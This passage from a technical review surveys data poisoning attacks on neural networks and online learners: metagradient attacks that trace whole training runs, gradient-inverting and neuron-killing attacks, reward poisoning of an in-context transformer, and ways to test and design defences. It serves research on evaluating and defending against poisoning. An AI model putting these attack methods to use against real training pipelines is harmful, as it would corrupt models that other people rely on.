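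In each round, the attacker trains a new network from random parameters on the current poisons, with the data in a new random order. REPLAY then computes the metagradient of the loss on a batch of validation images, and the attacker moves every poisoned value a fixed distance in the direction that increases this loss. Each metagradient is exact for only one run, but because the runs differ, the attacker can't fit the poisons to the peculiarities of any single run. This answers Huang and colleagues' objection about overfitting without shortening the trace.

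The attack reduced accuracy from 92.4 to 78 per cent, a drop nearly six times the share of data altered. That is below the 83 per cent that a one-layer network reaches when trained on clean data.

The best earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, reduced accuracy by less than one point under the same limits. It first finds a set of parameters that performs badly, then looks for poisons that make the training gradient zero at those parameters. Training would then leave a network with those parameters unchanged, but a network that starts from random parameters may never reach them. An attacker who never simulates training has no way to check whether it will.

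### When exact gradients are no use

Depth alone didn't produce this result. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training, the metagradients were often infinite and generally useless for improving the poisons. Other researchers had encountered similar problems since the 1990s, even with very small models.

This can happen because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive updates. If each update multiplies the result by 1.1, it exceeds the largest number 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can hold after 931 updates. The network in the poisoning experiment trained for roughly 1,900 or 2,900 updates, depending on whether the paper's main text or its table of settings gives the right number of epochs.

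A finite and exact derivative can also be useless. Suppose each update doubles any small difference between two networks. After 50 updates, a difference of one part in 10¹⁵ has grown to about 1. The derivative, about 10¹⁵, correctly describes the effect of changes smaller than one part in 10¹⁵, but the attacker wants to make vastly larger changes.

Abrupt switches inside the network cause a milder form of the same problem. Max pooling, a common operation in image classifiers, passes on only the largest of several neighboring values. Raising one of the smaller values has no effect until it overtakes the largest, so the attacker can't tell from the derivative that a bigger change would matter.

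Engstrom and colleagues' remedy was to change the training routine. They first needed a way to measure how well metagradients would work for a given routine, which they called metasmoothness:

1. Train three networks: one on the original data, one after a small random change to the images, and one after twice that change.
2. For each parameter, check whether the second half of the change moved it in the same direction as the first half.
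3. Average the agreements, giving more weight to parameters that moved further.

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a high value means that the effect of a small change predicts the effect of a larger one well. Scores were higher for wider networks, for networks that normalized their values before each nonlinear operation instead of after it, and for networks with smaller final outputs. For the poisoning experiment, Engstrom and colleagues also replaced max pooling with averaging. Metagradients could raise the loss further when the training routine was smoother. The smoothest routines were nearly as accurate as the best ones.

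A two-update trace largely avoids this problem, because a push that grows by 10 per cent per update has grown by only 21 per cent after two. But the attacker will misjudge lasting effects unless the trace is longer, and a long trace can amplify tiny changes until the gradient is useless. Longer traces become worthwhile when training is smoother. Planning further ahead had a similar drawback when the attacker's forecast was poor, but here the gradient can fail even though the simulation is perfect.

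#### How well metagradients predict

Later work has mostly used metagradients for purposes other than poisoning. For example, *GUILD* (2026) uses REPLAY to measure how each demonstration in a robot-style imitation task affects the finished policy, as a guide to what data to collect.

*MAGIC* (2025) is more relevant to poisoning. In it, Ilyas and Engstrom predict what would happen if some training examples were missing. They give every example a weight of 1, calculate the metagradient with respect to the weights, and assume that the effects of removing several examples add up. One metagradient then gives a prediction for every possible subset. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), these predictions match the results of actual retraining almost perfectly. Derivatives strictly describe only tiny changes, and removing an example is a much larger one, so this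 is good evidence that metagradients can be reliable when training is smooth.

MAGIC is weaker evidence that tracing the whole training run helps an attacker, because it predicts the behavior of a single run with fixed starting parameters and data order, which an attacker doesn't know for the victim's run. It also requires smooth training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which applies the method to models as they acquire a capability, likewise found that the validity of its results depends on the training recipe.

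### Does the extra depth explain the damage?

An attacker can smooth the network it simulates but can't make the victim train a smoothed one. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained a standard network on data containing the finished poisons. Its accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent. This loss of 10.2 points is about 70 per cent of the smoothed network's 14.4-point loss, and still far more than Gradient Cancelling achieved.

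The attacks differ in so many other ways that their results are hard to rank by depth:

| Attack | Updates traced | Goal | Permitted changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-gradient, deep network | All of a shortened run | Lower overall accuracy | 10 images added to about 1,000 | No significant effect |
| MetaPoison | 2 | Mislabel one image | 1% of images, barely visible | 40–90% success |
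| Gradient matching | 0 | Mislabel one image | 1% of images, barely visible | 90% success on ResNet-18 |
| Gradient Cancelling | 0 | Lower overall accuracy | 2.5% of images, any valid image | Less than 1 point lost |
| Metagradients | All | Lower overall accuracy | 2.5% of images, any valid image and label | 14.4 points lost |

Gradient matching also requires less information. The attacker needs only the images to be altered and one trained network of a similar kind to the victim's. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, the attacker has the whole training set and knows how the victim trains, apart from the random choices in each run.

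Huang and colleagues also aimed MetaPoison at overall accuracy, which allows a rough check across goals. With that goal, it added only a few percentage points of error. They suggest that it is hard for poisons to satisfy the many constraints that a whole set of test images imposes. But their changes had to be nearly invisible, whereas Engstrom and colleagues' did not, so depth is again only one of several differences.

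Tracing more of the training run may matter more for lowering overall accuracy than for making a network mislabel a single image. To change the label of one photograph, the poisons have to imitate one gradient, and the clean images do little to counteract them because few bear on that photograph. To lower overall accuracy, the poisons have to counteract what the network learns from all the clean images. If 2.5 per cent of the data is poisoned, the poisons' average gradient must be 39 times as large as the clean images' average gradient just to cancel it, and a fixed set of images would have to do this at every stage of training. It is probably easier to find changes to the network that training on clean data is slow to undo, but an attacker has to trace many training steps to recognize them.

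A simple experiment would settle whether tracing the whole run helps. It would repeat Engstrom and colleagues' attack on the same smoothed network with the same 1,000 images, but stop tracing after 2, 20, 200 and 2,000 updates. They didn't report such a test, and none of the later metagradient papers discussed here repeats the poisoning attack. The original results do show that a fixed set of poisons can do much more damage than attacks without simulation had suggested.

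### Watching the network instead of tracing the run

An attacker who can see the network during training can do even more damage while tracing much less of the training run. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) let the attacker remake the poisons at every update. The attacker knows the current parameters and the update rule but not the clean images in the next batch, so it estimates their gradient from similar data.

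The attacker first chooses a harmful gradient, for example one that would reverse the direction of learning. If a share α of the batch is poisoned and the clean images have the average gradient g, the poisons need an average gradient of

−(2 − α)g / α

to turn the batch's average from g into −g. At α = 0.01, this is 199 times as large as g and points the opposite way. The attacker then searches for images that produce a gradient close to the desired one. It may not exist, because a small color image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust and a network has far more parameters. Bouaziz and colleagues accordingly found that poisoned images do less damage overall than an attacker who can send any gradient directly.

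The poisons still reduced a network to the accuracy of random guessing (10 per cent on CIFAR-10), in some cases with only 1 per cent of the data poisoned. Engstrom and colleagues' attacker traced the entire run and altered 2.5 per cent of CIFAR-10, but the network kept 78 per cent accuracy. The two experiments used different networks and training settings, but the gap is so large that the first attacker's ability to see the parameters before each update probably explains most of it. Bouaziz and colleagues likewise attribute the earlier weakness of data poisoning to how little contact the attacker had with the model.

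Few attackers can see a network's parameters at every update. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) applies the idea to a dataset that the attacker poisons only once. The attacker starts from a saved network and builds a sequence of training examples, each time adding the one that minimizes the sum of the weights in a chosen layer. This sequence damages the network. The attacker then creates images whose gradients match the updates computed in that damaged state, and adds them to the training set of a new network.

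The attack exploits a weakness of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a neuron's weights become so negative that it outputs zero for every image, its gradient is also zero and it stops learning, so clean data can't easily repair it. The attacker can therefore predict that the damage will last without tracing thousands of updates.

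## What a test against short-sighted attackers shows about a defence

A defender who runs an attack and measures the damage learns that at least this much damage is possible. If a greedy attack fails, one that plans further ahead may still succeed. The failure of a planned attack is better evidence that the defence works, but a different planning horizon, a better solver or a different starting guess could change the result.

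A clairvoyant attack can give a bound in the other direction only if the solver finds the best sequence of alterations. The local solver that both Zhang and colleagues and Margiotta and colleagues used can't guarantee this. Margiotta and colleagues have no clairvoyant result for their two-layer network because the problem was too far from convex to solve.

Even an exact solution bounds only the attacker's total cost, which combines the damage with the perturbation cost, so it doesn't bound the damage alone. In the earlier linear example, an attacker who set the future weight ten times too high moved the student further than the best attacker did, but at a higher perturbation cost. A defender who cares only about damage should therefore repeat the test with several perturbation costs, or with a fixed limit on the alterations.

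A defender needs a proof to put an upper limit on the damage, such as the certificate of Bose and colleagues. They compared it with three simple attacks on linear image classifiers, with 1 to 5 per cent of the data poisoned. The attacker took one large gradient step, took several small ones, or flipped a label. The strongest of these attacks always did less damage than the certificate's limit. The worst case lies between that attack's damage and the limit. None of the three attacks plans ahead, so an attacker that did might do more damage.

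### Designing the comparison

A fair test of foresight keeps everything else the same:

- Every attack faces the same data streams, starting parameters, costs and limits. Several streams are better than one.
- The evaluator also runs the learner without an attack, and runs each attack on the learner without its defence.
- One of the attacks is a calibrated one-step attack. The attacker tunes its weight on the defended learner, because a defence can change how long pushes last.
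- The planned attacks use longer and longer horizons until the damage stops growing.
- The evaluator reports computing time beside damage, including the time for tuning and training.

Zhang and colleagues did much of this, but without a calibrated attack.

The comparison should include an undefended learner because a defence can make things worse. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), most defences increased the poisoned model's error, compared with using no defence, when the attacker put the most emphasis on avoiding detection. The attacker poisoned the data only once, so this result doesn't show the effect of planning further ahead.

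### When the damage stops growing

If doubling the horizon no longer increases the damage, it is tempting to conclude that the worst attack has been found. The measure of damage can make this conclusion wrong. Take again the linear student that closes 2 per cent of the remaining distance at each update, now with a perturbation cost of 0.9 and an attacker who wants it to reverse every label. A calculation gives:

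| Attack | How far the student moves towards the target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 0.022 | 100% |
| h = 10 | 0.170 | 100% |
| h = 20 | 0.273 | 100% |
| h = 50 | 0.426 | 100% |
| h = 80 | 0.485 | 100% |
| h = 100 | 0.504 | 0% |
| One step, future weight 50 | 0.526 | 0% |

An evaluator who measured only accuracy and stopped at h = 80 would report that the attack had no effect at any horizon. Measuring the student's position as well would give ample warning, and the calibrated one-step attack exposes the weakness while simulating only one update.

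A failed solver can also produce a plateau. Any 20-step plan becomes a 40-step plan if the attacker leaves the last 20 points unchanged. On the same forecast, the best 40-step plan must do at least as well for the attacker as this extended one, so if the solver returns a worse plan, it has failed. Starting the solver from the extended plan is an easy precaution.

Filters make this problem worse. When a filter rejects a point, the learner doesn't update, and a small change to the point still has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero, so the solver can't tell how to change the point. The evaluator can avoid this by restricting the search to points the filter accepts.

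The evaluator can check whether a bad forecast caused the plateau by giving the planner the real future data points. If the damage then rises sharply, the forecast was limiting the attack, and an attacker with better data could do more harm.

### Filters for online learners

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied filters for linear classifiers that update after every example. They considered two attackers, both of whom know the filter's rule:

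- The **semi-online** attacker knows the whole clean stream, can insert a limited number of examples anywhere, and cares only about the final classifier.
- The **fully-online** attacker knows only the past, can insert examples only at preset positions, and wants the classifier to do badly on clean examples throughout the stream.

They analyzed four defences and tested all except the labeling oracle:

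| Defence | Which examples it accepts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | Those with a short enough feature vector | At every limit, since a simple attack quickly reaches any target |
| Labeling oracle | Those whose label comes from a trusted annotator | When correctly labeled examples, however small, can push straight towards the target |
| Distance to center | Those close to the center of their class | When the limit exceeds the distance from either class center to the origin |
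| Slab | Those close to their class center, measured only along the line between the two centers | When the limit is loose enough to accept a point at the origin |

For the last three, Wang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack can reach its target. Each accepted example moves the classifier in a direction that depends only on the example's features and label. If all the permitted directions lie on one side of a plane and the target lies on the other, no sequence of examples can reach the target, however far ahead the attacker plans. The proof rules out only that particular target, so an attacker might still reach a different harmful classifier. For the two filters based on class centers, the proof also assumes that the attacker can't change the clean data used to set them up.

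In the semi-online tests, the attacker added 80 to 200 examples at the end of the stream and tried to reverse the classifier. On some datasets, the slab filter met the conditions for blocking this attack while still accepting 70 to 80 per cent of the clean data. Choosing all the added examples together usually worked best, but the greedy method of Liu and colleagues was also effective. The attacker faced no penalty for large alterations, so a greedy attacker had no reason to make them too small.

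The attacker supplied 10 per cent of the stream in the fully-online tests. The slab filter was again the best defence, and it still kept errors low when Wang and colleagues doubled the attacker's share. The distance filter beat the norm limit on three datasets but not on movie reviews, where attacks on weakly defended classifiers caused more errors than there were inserted examples. Error rates were mostly lowest when a filter accepted 70 or 90 per cent of the clean data, because stricter filters slowed learning and looser ones let in too much poison.

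Clean data repair the damage faster in some tasks than in others. Wang and colleagues prove that, with one feature and one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, the attacker can cause errors on at most 10 per cent of the clean examples. In another task, which has 10,000 features, each clean example carries information about only one feature, but a poisoned example can push 1,000 features in the wrong direction at once. The same share of poison can therefore cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples, with more than 99 per cent probability.

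But the fully-online attackers were short-sighted. Wang and colleagues found that existing planning methods needed too much computation for long streams with many features, or required knowing the whole stream. Their attackers tried to move the learner from its current state towards a fixed bad classifier, ignoring the clean examples still to come. The low error rates under the slab filter are therefore not evidence that it would withstand an attacker that plans ahead, except where the impossibility proof applies.

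More recent work leaves the same gap. *Online AutoML* (2026) tests adversarial training (training a model on attacked data) on five learners for network traffic streams. At the highest poisoning rate, the best F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) were 0.904 against flipped labels and 0.933 against added noise. Neither attack requires simulating the learner. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most filters assume only a small share of the data is poisoned, while an attacker on a continual learner may control all the data for one task.

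### Attackers who adapt

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) compares attackers that differ in how adaptive they are. The learner is a transformer that learns from the actions and rewards recorded in its context while its parameters stay fixed. It chooses 500 times among five options with unknown average rewards. The attacker can change the reward the learner sees on about 40 per cent of the steps.

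The non-adaptive attacker adds a fixed amount to each option's rewards. The adaptive attacker is another transformer, which reads the history before choosing each change. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained both to reduce the learner's true reward over all 500 steps, so the comparison tests the effect of adaptivity, not horizon length.

For the defence, they trained the learner and its attackers at the same time. The table gives the regret, which is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option:

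| Learner | No attack | Random fixed amounts | Trained, non-adaptive attack | Trained, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 12.1 | 37.3 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Trained against non-adaptive attackers | 13.8 | 39.7 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

The learner trained against non-adaptive attackers looks well protected until it is tested against an adaptive one. Its regret is then 88.1, with a margin of error of 20, so it may do no better than the learner without adversarial training. Training against adaptive attackers leads to much lower regret in that test, but higher regret under the other attacks.

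Random amounts did more damage than the trained non-adaptive attack to the learner trained against non-adaptive attackers (39.7 versus 22.8). The non-adaptive attacker could have chosen any of those random amounts within the same budget, so its training had not found the most damaging fixed attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested each learner with attackers from a different training run, which were not tuned to that copy of the learner. The figures for trained attacks are therefore lower bounds too, even though the attackers considered the whole future.

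One could test foresight with the same setup by training adaptive attackers to reduce only the next reward, or the next ten, and comparing them with the 500-step version.

### Defences that shorten the useful horizon

A defender can also reduce how much an attacker gains from planning. Few measurements of this exist, so the figures below are calculations for the earlier single-parameter learner. An attacker who plans about 100 steps ahead can bring that learner close to the best resting point of 0.5.

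Suppose a filter blocks any push above 0.1. An attacker who plans six steps ahead already pushes at that limit all the time, and the learner settles at 0.1, so planning further ahead changes nothing. The filter reduces both the damage and how far ahead it is useful to plan. With more parameters, though, the attacker could still gain by planning the direction of the pushes.

Faster forgetting shortens the attacker's useful planning horizon, but it doesn't necessarily make a learner safer. If the learner keeps only 90 per cent of a displacement per update instead of 98, half of a push's lasting effect arrives within about seven updates instead of 34. The best attack still brings the learner to 0.5, because each push also moves it further, and the plain greedy attack improves from 0.02 to 0.09.

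Weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, limits the damage. Margiotta and colleagues used it for two of their image classifiers, which stopped short of the attacker's target even when attacks carried almost no penalty for the attacker. But weight decay also kept these classifiers some distance from the correct function when attacks were practically absent.

If the defender restores a trusted model every 20 updates, the effect of an attack can last no more than 20 updates. An attacker who replaces every clean point with the target moves the learner at most 33 per cent of the way to it, and 19 per cent on average. Each reset also erases everything the learner has learned from clean data since the previous one.

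*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a defence that resets the model only when it detects an attack. It computes a score from the last two updates, cancelling the influence of earlier tasks. If the score is far above its recent average, the learner returns to the model from two tasks earlier. In tests with 100 image-classification tasks, ten of them poisoned, the defence detected every attack. On one of the two datasets, CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of a learner that was never attacked.

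For linear regression with poisoned labels and a threshold derived from the theory, the final error has a bound proportional to K²/T, where K of the T tasks are poisoned, however far ahead the attacker plans. But the tests used the recent average as the threshold, and the attacks came at random times. The tests therefore don't rule out that an attacker who plans ahead might raise that average gradually before making a large change.

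Bose and colleagues added random noise to a mean estimator's updates and report much lower error under attack than without it. This result is hard to explain because the noise averages zero. A steady attack therefore shifts the average estimate just as far, and its effect fades just as slowly, while the noise adds further error. Noise also appears in their certificate only in a term that raises the bound. There is little reason to expect noise to reduce how far ahead an attacker can usefully plan against this kind of learner, and the measured benefit needs to be reproduced against other attacks.
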